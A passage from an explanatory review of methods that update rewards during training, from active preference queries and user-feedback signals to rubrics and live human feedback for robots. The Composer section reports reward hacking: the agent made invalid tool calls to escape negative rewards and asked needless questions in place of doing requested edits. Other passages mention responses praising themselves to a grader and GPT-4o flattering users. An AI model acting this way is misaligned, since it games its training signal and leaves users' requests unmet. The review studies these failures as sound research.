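The result is also very sensitive to the exponents. A tenfold gain at 20,000 choices grows to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed version as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain would be about 230-fold. The curves support the view that the advantage grows with more data, but they don't establish its size.

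### Simulated judges and missing details

A simulator rather than people made all 200,000 choices. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained by Google on real human feedback scored the two responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into a probability. The simulator then drew a winner at random with that probability. This makes the choices noisy, as human choices are, but the noise has exactly the form that the learning algorithm assumes. Real annotators also differ from one another, get tired and change their standards. A simulator also answers at once, while a pipeline with people would have to wait for 64 judgements before each of its roughly 3,000 updates.

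The same simulator also calculated the win rates. If it overvalues confident language, for example, a policy that learns to sound confident scores higher in both training and the final test. The experiment shows how quickly each version learns the simulator's preferences, which are not quite the same as people's. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, which makes its choices too complex for the policy to imitate easily. That is reasonable, but only a trial with human judges could confirm it.

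As of early December 2026, neither such a trial nor a replication seems to have been published. Replication would be difficult because the prompts came from an internal Google collection and the researchers say they intended "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". For example, they give no value for ε. They also tested only one size of policy, so it is unknown whether the saving would be larger or smaller for a much bigger model.

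### Does choosing the questions help elsewhere?

Other researchers have tested parts of the approach, mostly on smaller models and always with simulated judges. The most similar work is *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), which uses disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts to send to the judge. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picks the response it scores highest. If the picks are spread widely, the judge provides the label, and if the models mostly agree, the ensemble provides it. The policy trains on both kinds of label with the DPO loss. The ensemble trains only on the judge's labels, because training on its own labels would reinforce its mistakes.

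On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following judged by a separate language model, this method scored higher with fewer labels. The scores below are win rates adjusted for response length. SEA, an earlier method, also uses an ensemble of reward models but is less selective about which prompts to label.

| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% with 64,000 labels | 14.2% with 45,300 | 15.3% with 31,500 |
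| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40.5% with 38,400 labels | 44.4% with 27,300 | 44.4% with 18,300 |

Singhal and colleagues ran a control that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random. This control did worse at every label budget, so the benefit came from choosing the right prompts and not simply from asking less often. The savings are far smaller than tenfold, but the baselines were already online methods. The 8-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. The judge in training was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, and the researchers leave real human feedback to future work.

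*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about active selection. It compared active with random selection in online DPO, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The paper's explanation is that a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. Selection did help with the fragile Gemma-2B. With random pairs, some of its harmlessness runs collapsed, and its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge, whereas it barely changed with selected pairs.

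The two findings are compatible because the selection rules have little in common. Oh and colleagues, who had no ensemble of reward models, selected the prompts on which the policy's own output was most unpredictable, and then took the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A policy can be unpredictable because a prompt has many good answers, and a large gap marks a pair that the model already ranks confidently, so neither criterion measures what the reward model has yet to learn. Their result is a good reason to be sceptical of stand-ins for uncertainty that take little compute, but it provides little evidence about the method used at DeepMind.

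Even a sound measure of uncertainty can lead an algorithm to ask useless questions. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study optimistic algorithms, which favour responses whose reward might turn out to be high. Suppose response A is better than B and C, which are equally bad, and the algorithm measures rewards relative to A. It has never tried A, so it is unsure how B and C compare with it. Because it is optimistic, it produces B and C and asks the judge to compare them, which reveals nothing about how either compares with A.

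Li and Yan prove that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck like this for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the maximum reward to β. With a ratio of 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference model doesn't solve the problem, because if the reference model is poor, the new response nearly always wins and the label is again uninformative. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the standard of comparison improves during training. The DeepMind rule avoids the mismatch in the example because it measures uncertainty about the same pair that it sends to the judge. But it can only choose among 16 responses from the policy, so it can't send the judge a good response that the policy almost never produces.

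Researchers also disagree about which pairs are informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties in predicted reward, since these are the most ambiguous. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used nearly the opposite rule. They collected responses from 30 open-weight models, estimated the quality of each with an ensemble, and asked a language model to judge pairs that plausibly had a large gap in quality. The resulting datasets matched or beat conventionally built ones with as little as a sixth of the labels. They also did better than datasets built by seeking the greatest uncertainty.

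Part of the disagreement may come from how the methods use labelled pairs. DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, so a clear contrast between good and bad is valuable. The DeepMind algorithm can use labels on disputed pairs to improve the reward model, then train the policy on other pairs with the widest gaps in score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with large gaps were also better for training reward models.

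## Can the reward be updated without paid annotators?

Choosing better questions reduces the number of comparisons a pipeline needs, but someone still has to make them. Users of a deployed model already give a lot of unpaid feedback when they complain, say thank you, or keep or delete the model's code, and several projects turn these reactions into a reward. Other methods collect nothing new from people and update the reward model from the policy's own responses. All of these methods still use human judgement, though some use it only before training starts.

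### What users write

A user who replies "no, the meeting is on Tuesday" has judged the previous response without being asked. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) builds a reward from such replies with two small language models. The first, the static scorer, takes only the reply as input and estimates the probability that it is negative, neutral or positive. The second, the adaptive scorer, takes the prompt and the response and is trained to predict the static scorer's ratings, so it can also score responses that nobody has replied to. The reward is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". If the probabilities are 2% positive, 90% neutral and 8% negative, the reward is −0.06 and the policy hardly changes.

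Unlike the static scorer, the adaptive scorer keeps training as replies arrive. Some of its training steps use old sentiment data instead. This technique, called experience replay, limits forgetting. In a test with school mathematics problems, training without replay raised the scorer's accuracy on the new task from 53.5% to 60.6% but lowered its accuracy on general sentiment from 73.8% to 59.3%. With replay in about half the steps, accuracy was 56.4% on the new task and 70.9% on general sentiment.

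The policy learns from the difference between the scores of its new response and a stored earlier one. The published formula subtracts these scores in the wrong order, which would make better responses less likely, but this is presumably a misprint.

Zhang tested whether the adaptive scorer could follow changing preferences by switching the feedback to favour a new kind of task every 500 training steps: general instructions, then mathematics, then common-sense questions, then chat. When more than two preferences overlapped, the feedback on the oldest one turned negative. The scorer followed this reversal on general instructions, where its scores fell by 9.4%, but its mathematics scores fell by only 0.5%. It also had to rescore its stored examples regularly, because without rescoring, both scores rose after the feedback turned negative.

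This test involved only the scorer. The reported average gains of 3.3% over PPO and 7.6% over DPO come from a separate experiment in which Zhang kept the scorer fixed and compared ways of training a policy, so they are not evidence that updating the reward helped. The same scorer also chose the preferred response in each DPO training pair and graded the final policies, which favours methods that train directly on its scores. When Zhang used human-labelled comparisons instead, the advantage over DPO disappeared. GPT-5 preferred the DPO-trained model to the starting model 57% of the time, against 54% for the model trained with Zhang's method.

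The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and stock phrases of praise or condemnation instead of replies from live users. Zhang lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

The pipeline runs automatically once the static scorer exists, but that scorer depends on earlier human judgements. It learned from 78,630 messages in four emotion and sentiment datasets, and Zhang decided which emotions count as satisfaction and which, such as sadness and fear, count as dissatisfaction. A bereaved user's sadness could therefore lower the score of a good response.

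Real conversations contain far fewer clear judgements than these datasets. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then used a large language model to sort a larger set of messages by user satisfaction and discarded those that remained unclear, which left 186,000 examples for training a reward model without preference pairs.

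Users are sometimes wrong to complain, especially when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers had the language model look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. These few corrections raised the share of test pairs in which the smaller of their two reward models chose the correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

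The resulting reward models were competitive with conventional ones, but not better on every test. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test of choosing accurate answers over wrong ones that are presented more attractively, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model tested. On the more general RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, while the best competing model scored 95.1%. For a fixed amount of data, drawing the examples from ten times as many users also improved the results, which is an advantage of using feedback from users rather than a small team of annotators.

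Peng and colleagues then used their reward model to label responses for online DPO, and the policy improved at mathematics, instruction-following and creative writing. But their reward model learned from old conversations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy's own users keep updating its reward. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from a fixed dataset of users' conversations and leaves continual updating of a deployed model to future work.

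Using the content of users' complaints doesn't always help, even on fixed data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested using this content as well as the fact that the user complained. Adding the content helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

### What users do

A programmer can judge a suggestion without writing anything, by accepting it or carrying on typing. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on these choices. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified rule: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

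0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The real rule also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor applies the rule directly to each user's action instead of fitting a reward model to predict acceptance. It then updates the policy and deploys the new version to collect more data, because the method requires responses from the current policy. One cycle of deployment and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor collects feedback and updates the policy live, but the reward formula changes only when an engineer edits it.

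The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles larger jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It checks the new version against a set of coding tests before releasing it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

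Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5 at the same time. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, but Cursor measured them on real work, which most research on live rewards doesn't do. Cursor doesn't publish the number of users or the statistical uncertainty. The first two measures also probably resemble the signals Composer trains on, so they aren't fully independent tests of quality.

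Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor processed its data. Composer reads files and runs commands through structured requests called tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1 point. An edit with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from an invalid call.

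Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write, so the rate of editing fell steeply. A zero reward for doing nothing works well for Tab, since a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for a piece of work, and doing nothing leaves that request unmet, which the reward did not penalise.

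Engineers fixed both problems. They started counting broken tool calls as negative examples, and after monitoring revealed the fall in editing, they changed the reward function to stabilise it. The system did not rewrite the reward automatically in either case. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process in training the next version, with staff watching for unexpected habits and occasionally adding a reward to counter them. For example, they had seen the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stop using every tool except the terminal.

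Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job notice when the model doesn't help. They say a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of these cases it didn't. Users noticed Composer's needless questions and were irritated by them, but it kept asking until an engineer changed the rule. Rewarding approval more directly has its own risks, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

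There is little independent evidence about this approach, because few organisations have enough users to try it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the Tab system. A plug-in for a code editor records acceptance when the user presses the Tab key, and rejection after ten seconds or another edit. But RLinf lacked enough real users, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that the training method can raise the scores a language model gives, but it is little evidence of how well the method works with real programmers' choices.

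### The policy's own responses

A reward model can also be updated without any reaction from users. SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, starts with a reward model that has already learned from preference pairs. It adds a second output, called the value head, that predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. This prediction serves as a dividing line between good and bad responses. Each training step has four stages:

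1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. SAVE discards responses whose scores are too close to the dividing line. It labels the rest good or bad according to which side they fall on, and skips any prompt that has only one kind left.
3. The reward model trains to move the good responses further above the line and the bad ones further below it. The value head then trains to predict the group's new average score.
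4. The updated reward model scores the same responses again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

If the line is at 1.5 and three responses score 3.0, 1.6 and 0.2, SAVE would probably discard the one that scores 1.6 early in training. The required distance from the line shrinks as training proceeds, so the reward model learns from clear cases first and from closer ones later.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter reward model and a 4-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on six standard benchmarks.

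| Update to the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Further training on stored preference pairs | 76.4% |
| Pairs of the policy's highest- and lowest-scored responses | 76.1% |
| Group average used directly as the dividing line | 68.6% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

SAVE's total gain was 1.3 points, of which 0.5 remained when the policy was held fixed. The other 0.8 is the best estimate of what the changing policy contributed, and about two-thirds of it came from a single benchmark. SAVE averaged 76.8% and 76.5% with two other algorithms for training the policy. The evidence that live updating helps is therefore fairly weak, although SAVE did improve the reward model without new labels.

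The policy also improved. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.7% with the original frozen reward model to 53.3% with SAVE. But a fresh policy trained on the finished reward model did even better, at 54.2%. With a smaller policy, the three win rates were 16.3%, 17.9% and 20.2%. The fresh policy probably did better because it had the improved reward model from its first step. For these models, the live run was therefore useful mainly for the improved reward model it produced.

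R2M feeds the policy's activations into the reward model. It relies on a finding by Huang and colleagues that responses with the same preference label tended to produce more similar activations in the policy's deeper layers than responses with different labels. A small added module combines these activations with the reward model's own representation of the response, and only this module and the final scoring layer change during training. The influence of the activations increases gradually because the module has to learn how to use them.

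With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward model's accuracy on a test set was 72.3% without the module. Adding an untrained module reduced it to 69.2%, and training the module raised it to 78.6%. The test labels came from an AI judge, so the gain measures agreement with that judge, not directly with people. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. When the researchers replaced the activations with random noise, the win rate was 25.4%, so the activations seem to contain useful information.

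A simpler version that updated the scoring layer without the activations was much less reliable. It reached 31.0% in the same chat test, but its win rate in a summarisation test was only 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for a frozen reward model and 81.6% for R2M. *The Flip Side of RLHF* found almost no benefit from a similar update. It suggests that when the highest- and lowest-scored responses are equally good, training the reward model to separate them teaches it to reward superficial differences. In the same researchers' comparison, R2M raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by only 0.3 points, so its large gains may not carry over to other models.

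All the human judgement in SAVE and R2M comes from the data used to train the original reward model and from the developers who choose that model and the prompts.

### Rewriting the criteria during training

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Developers can then revise the reward by rewriting the list, and the revision is readable, unlike a change to a network's parameters.

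In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and writes some permanent criteria. At every training step, the language model compares several of the policy's reports and adds positive criteria for strengths that the existing criteria miss and negative ones for bad habits. One such habit was copying source text word for word, which made citations look accurate.

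Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for identifying the right drug trial and 1 point for explaining the dose, and subtracts 1 point for copying. The formula divides a report's points by the total positive points available, which is 3 here. A report that identifies the trial, half explains the dose and copies its sources therefore gets (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. Without the negative criterion, it would get 0.83.

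To keep the list short, the method retains the added criteria on which the current reports' scores vary most. It drops any criterion that gives every report the same score, since that criterion can't help rank them. The drawback is that if all the reports share a bad habit, a criterion against it penalises them equally, so the method drops that criterion.

Rewriting the rubrics improved average performance by up to 2 points over keeping the initial ones, and the gap widened as training went on. The choice of initial criteria also mattered. In a separate comparison of fixed rubrics, training with criteria based on search results gave an average score of 56.7, against 55.6 for criteria written without searching and 54.8 for one general rubric. The model had scored 54.7 before this training. Higher training rewards did not always come with better benchmark results.

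OpenAI's language models wrote and applied the criteria, so the policy may simply have been learning from a stronger model. Shao and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the policy's own starting model in both roles. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with OpenAI's models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning, so most of the gain did not depend on a stronger model.

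Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, keep people more involved. Human annotators wrote the initial rubrics, which contain about 49,000 criteria for some 3,400 training prompts, and those criteria are kept. During training, a language model compares responses from the current policy with those from an earlier one and adds criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover.

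The researchers give the example of a chemistry question whose only criterion awards points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. A response that says this gets full marks whether it adds irrelevant chemistry or a useful remark about how specific the test is. New criteria could distinguish the two responses. They could also counter self-praise, where a response says its own advice is highly relevant and the language model grading it treats the claim as true. The method improved results by up to 8% over the human-written rubrics alone.

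Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric limits the error in the policy's update, so adding a missing criterion tightens the limit. But the proof assumes that the criteria in the rubric belong to the true set and have the right weights, which is no longer the case if a language model invents a bad criterion.

More recent methods also train the model that writes the rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates it alongside the policy within each training step. One reason is that a fixed rubric can be too strict early in training, so every response scores badly and the policy has little to learn from. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides the updates between the policy and the rubric writer according to how informative the current rewards are.

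### Can the loop correct its own errors?

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers and gives a long response 2 points and a short one 1, although people would prefer the short one. SAVE would set its dividing line at about 1.5, label the long response good and raise its score. R2M would do much the same if these were the highest- and lowest-scored responses to the prompt. Neither update includes any information about which response people would prefer.

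Discarding close cases helps with random errors, but it doesn't remove mistakes the reward model makes confidently. *The Flip Side of RLHF* proves that training the policy tends to produce responses that expose the reward model's errors, assuming the policy drifts towards such errors. However, the reward model then learns from its own labels for those responses, so the errors may not be corrected. R2M has a similar limitation. It includes a term that widens the differences between scores. Random noise in the scores cancels out on average, as Huang and colleagues show, but a consistent preference for long answers would not.

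These methods can still improve a reward model that is right most of the time. Training on many clear and mostly correct cases may help it judge less clear ones, which probably explains the measured gains. But if most of those cases share an error, training will tend to make it worse.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied this danger in tasks with checkable answers, where it is easier to measure. One common method has the policy answer a question several times, then rewards the most frequent answer. If six out of ten attempts agree on the correct answer, every reward is right. If six agree on the same wrong answer and three are correct, the method rewards the six and gives nothing to the three, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong and the next update makes the wrong answer more common.

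In controlled experiments on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones, even when the total amount of error was the same. To address this, they pooled the answers of several different policies, so that one policy's confident mistake was less likely to be treated as correct. This improved results by 6.2% over the best method that relied on a single policy, and came within 3.6% of training with the true answers. Pooling can't help when all the policies make the same mistake, which may well happen if they learned from similar data.

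Evidence from outside the loop is a more direct safeguard. The search results in *DR Tulu* can contradict a claim that the policy makes confidently, and the human-written criteria in Rezaei and colleagues' method still apply whatever the language model adds. A small number of correct labels can also help a lot. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-generated labels as the main cause of collapse in this kind of training, and obtains a limited number of true labels for the examples where a correction would change the update most. Training still collapsed when the examples were chosen in other ways. The selected labels produced strong gains even without the self-generated ones. In mathematics, such labels come from an answer key, but for most of what a chatbot writes, they would have to come from a person.

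## How are rewards updated live for robots and game agents?

A person watching a robot or a video game can react to each movement within a second, so feedback can reach the agent while it is still acting. That feedback is hard to interpret because pressing a "good" key could mean that an action was right, or only that it was better than what the agent usually does. Designers have to build the algorithm around one meaning or the other.

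### A model of the trainer's approval

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats each key press as a rating of what the agent has just done. The trainer watches a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a loop that repeats at every time step:

1. The agent checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the previous step.
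2. If so, it compares the signal with its model's prediction for the last action and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It predicts the trainer's signal for every action now available and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The model doesn't change when the trainer is silent, because silence may mean that the trainer is distracted or has finished.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, since an action's benefits may come much later. TAMER uses only the trainer's next signal, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences. In Tetris, for example, a trainer can disapprove of a badly placed piece as soon as it lands, although the gap it leaves may cause trouble only several moves later. The agent also doesn't need to try random actions, because repeated disapproval lowers the predicted feedback for a bad action until a different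 action has the highest prediction.

Reaction time complicates the second step. Tetris agents place less than one piece per second, so it is clear which action a key press refers to. But in Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press refers to some moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If a time step has just ended when the trainer presses the key, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

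Live approval from human trainers gave agents a fast start, but the trainers' skill limited the final result. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The four other methods in the comparison had cleared between zero and five lines by then. The best of those methods cleared more than 580,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, 19 trainers' agents learned faster at first than a standard algorithm, though a version of the algorithm tuned for longer training caught up after five attempts.

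A trainer's own playing ability doesn't always limit the agent. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extended TAMER to more complex inputs, nine people each trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

### Why praise fades as the agent improves

TAMER works best if the trainer always gives the same action the same rating. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but hadn't tested this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found clear evidence that people's ratings depend on how the agent has behaved before.

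The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers had programmed all the dog's moves in advance. In the first two attempts, some participants saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and some saw it take the best route. In the third, every dog took the detour.

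All participants saw the same first step in that third attempt, but on average they praised it only when it improved on what the dog had done before. The average rating was +9.8 among participants who had seen the dog cross the green squares, −18.3 among those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in the same situation. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where turning left is worth 10 points and turning right is worth 6. A trainer who gives feedback equal to the advantage would respond as follows:

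| Chance that the robot turns left | Average value | Feedback for left | Feedback for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | +2 | −2 |
| 90% | 9.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −4 |

Turning left is worth 10 points in every row, but the praise for it disappears as the robot learns, whereas an ordinary reward would stay the same. The robot also can't treat this feedback as a score to maximise. In each row, the feedback averages zero when each value is weighted by how often the robot receives it, so a robot that guesses collects as much on average as one that always chooses correctly.

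An agent that adds up real trainers' feedback as a reward can learn the wrong behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which such agents fell into loops that kept earning praise. For example, a dog rewarded for returning to the path could earn more by repeatedly leaving it and coming back.

### Changing the policy directly

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, has no model of the trainer's approval. It applies the feedback straight to the policy:

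change in parameters = step size × feedback × gradient of log π(action)

In COACH, approval makes an action more likely and disapproval makes it less likely, and the updates get smaller as the person gives less praise. Like online DPO, COACH uses live feedback to change the policy without a separate reward function, but it learns from ratings instead of comparisons.

An experiment with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, showed the difference. The trainer used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many approvals in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then approved once, and the robot moved forward. Suppose the model predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single approval worth 1 is below the prediction for staying, so the update lowers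 that prediction, and the robot moves once it falls below 3. Under COACH, any approval for staying makes staying more likely.

COACH deals with delay by applying each signal to the decision made about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the decisions before it. For ordinary signals, this weight halves about every 0.45 seconds. For a special signal worth +4, it halves about every four minutes, so the signal can reinforce a whole sequence of actions. A trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it a +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

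COACH learned all five behaviours in the study, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. The study was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because one of the researchers did the training, using techniques designed to suit COACH.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn worse behaviour than it should, even when the feedback really is an advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for this and two other kinds of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH for Minecraft agents that learn from raw pixels.

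### Turning live scores into comparisons

COACH stops learning when the trainer leaves because it updates only when it receives feedback. GUIDE, a method from 2024, avoids this by combining live feedback with a reward model. For the first few minutes, a person continuously scores the agent between −1 and 1, and GUIDE adds this score to the game's own infrequent reward, which is reward shaping by Bahrpeyma's definition. Meanwhile, GUIDE trains a network to predict the person's scores, and this network provides the scores after the person leaves.

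The weakness is that the network has to predict scores from a person whose standards change. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the recordings from the GUIDE study and found that one person often gave nearly identical behaviour very different scores at different times. Their method leaves the live phase unchanged but uses the scores differently:

1. It groups each person's scores into overlapping windows of ten, which cover five seconds of play.
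2. It compares every pair of short clips within a window and labels the one with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie.
3. It fits a separate reward model to each person's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Each of these models votes on every pair of clips, with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip. The share of votes becomes a new label.
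5. A final reward model learns from the new labels and guides the agent's training after the people have left.

Suppose a person scores two clips at 0.7 and 0.3 early in a session. Their standards can rise within minutes, so they might then score two similar clips at 0.1 and −0.3. A network that predicts scores gets contradictory targets, but the first clip ranks higher in both pairs. The method also uses each score in several pairs, so a ten-minute session at two scores per second gives about 10,800 different pairs.

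Voting reduces the influence of careless or unusual trainers. Each tie counts as half a vote, so if 35 of the 50 models predict a preference for the first clip, 5 for the second and 10 a tie, the label is (35 + 5) / 50 = 0.8. The final model therefore learns how strongly people agree as well as which clip most of them prefer.

The 50 participants had each guided agents in three games: five minutes of Bowling, ten minutes of a treasure hunt and ten minutes of one-against-one hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen started from the agents saved at the end of these sessions and trained them without people for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each of the other games. They compared two versions of their method, one that stops at each person's own reward model and one that adds the voting, with three baselines:

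| Baseline | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The game's infrequent reward only |
| Expert-designed reward (not in Bowling) | Added terms for distance and area explored |
| GUIDE | A network that predicts people's scores |

With the 15 participants who had done best on cognitive tests, the individual reward models beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 participants, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. The voting version performed best in both groups, and it also beat the expert-designed reward in the two games that had one.

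Removing either the short windows or the ties made the individual version worse. Ji and Chen also tried fitting one reward model to everyone's data without voting. This model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two more complex games, probably because different people's labels conflicted.

These results support local comparisons as a way to use changing scores, but the reward is no longer live in the second phase, when the final model stays frozen for up to five times as long as the person was present. The experiment doesn't show whether occasional new scores would have helped. Voting also needs many trainers, so it offers little to someone teaching a single robot at home.

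### Rewriting the reward as a program

A person can explain in words what is wrong with an agent's movement, whereas a rating or comparison only shows that the movement is bad. A language model can then turn the explanation into changes to the reward. In these methods, the reward is a short computer program that calculates a score from quantities such as speed and joint angles.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) first automated this process without human comments. GPT-4 reads a task description and the part of the simulator's code that defines what can be measured, then writes 16 reward programs. Each working program trains its own policy. Eureka keeps the program whose policy scores highest on a separate measure of success, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of it after seeing how each part of the reward changed during training. Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated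 robot tasks. On nine of those tasks, the average score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 wasn't shown how each part of the reward had changed.

The automatic version needs a formula for success, which is hard to write for something like a natural running style. In the human-feedback version, GPT-4 writes one program per round, and a person watches the resulting robot and comments on it. The first program for a human-shaped robot, simplified here, rewarded speed and penalised wasted effort:

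```
reward = forward_speed
reward -= energy_cost + joint_limit_cost
```

The robot learned to move forward in squat jumps. The person asked for something closer to running, and GPT-4 added three terms:

```
reward = forward_speed
reward -= energy_cost + joint_limit_cost
reward += leg_difference
reward -= feet_off_ground
reward += upright_torso
```

Both programs also penalise falling. The new robot alternated its legs but kept its body very low, like a duck. After another comment and revision, it hopped on one foot. The reward term meant to encourage alternating legs measures only a difference in position at a single moment, so a robot can earn it without alternating its legs. A written reward is as readable as a rubric, but a revision can undo an earlier correction. GPT-4's fourth program discouraged hopping but dropped the earlier penalty for a low body, and the person had to ask for it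 back.

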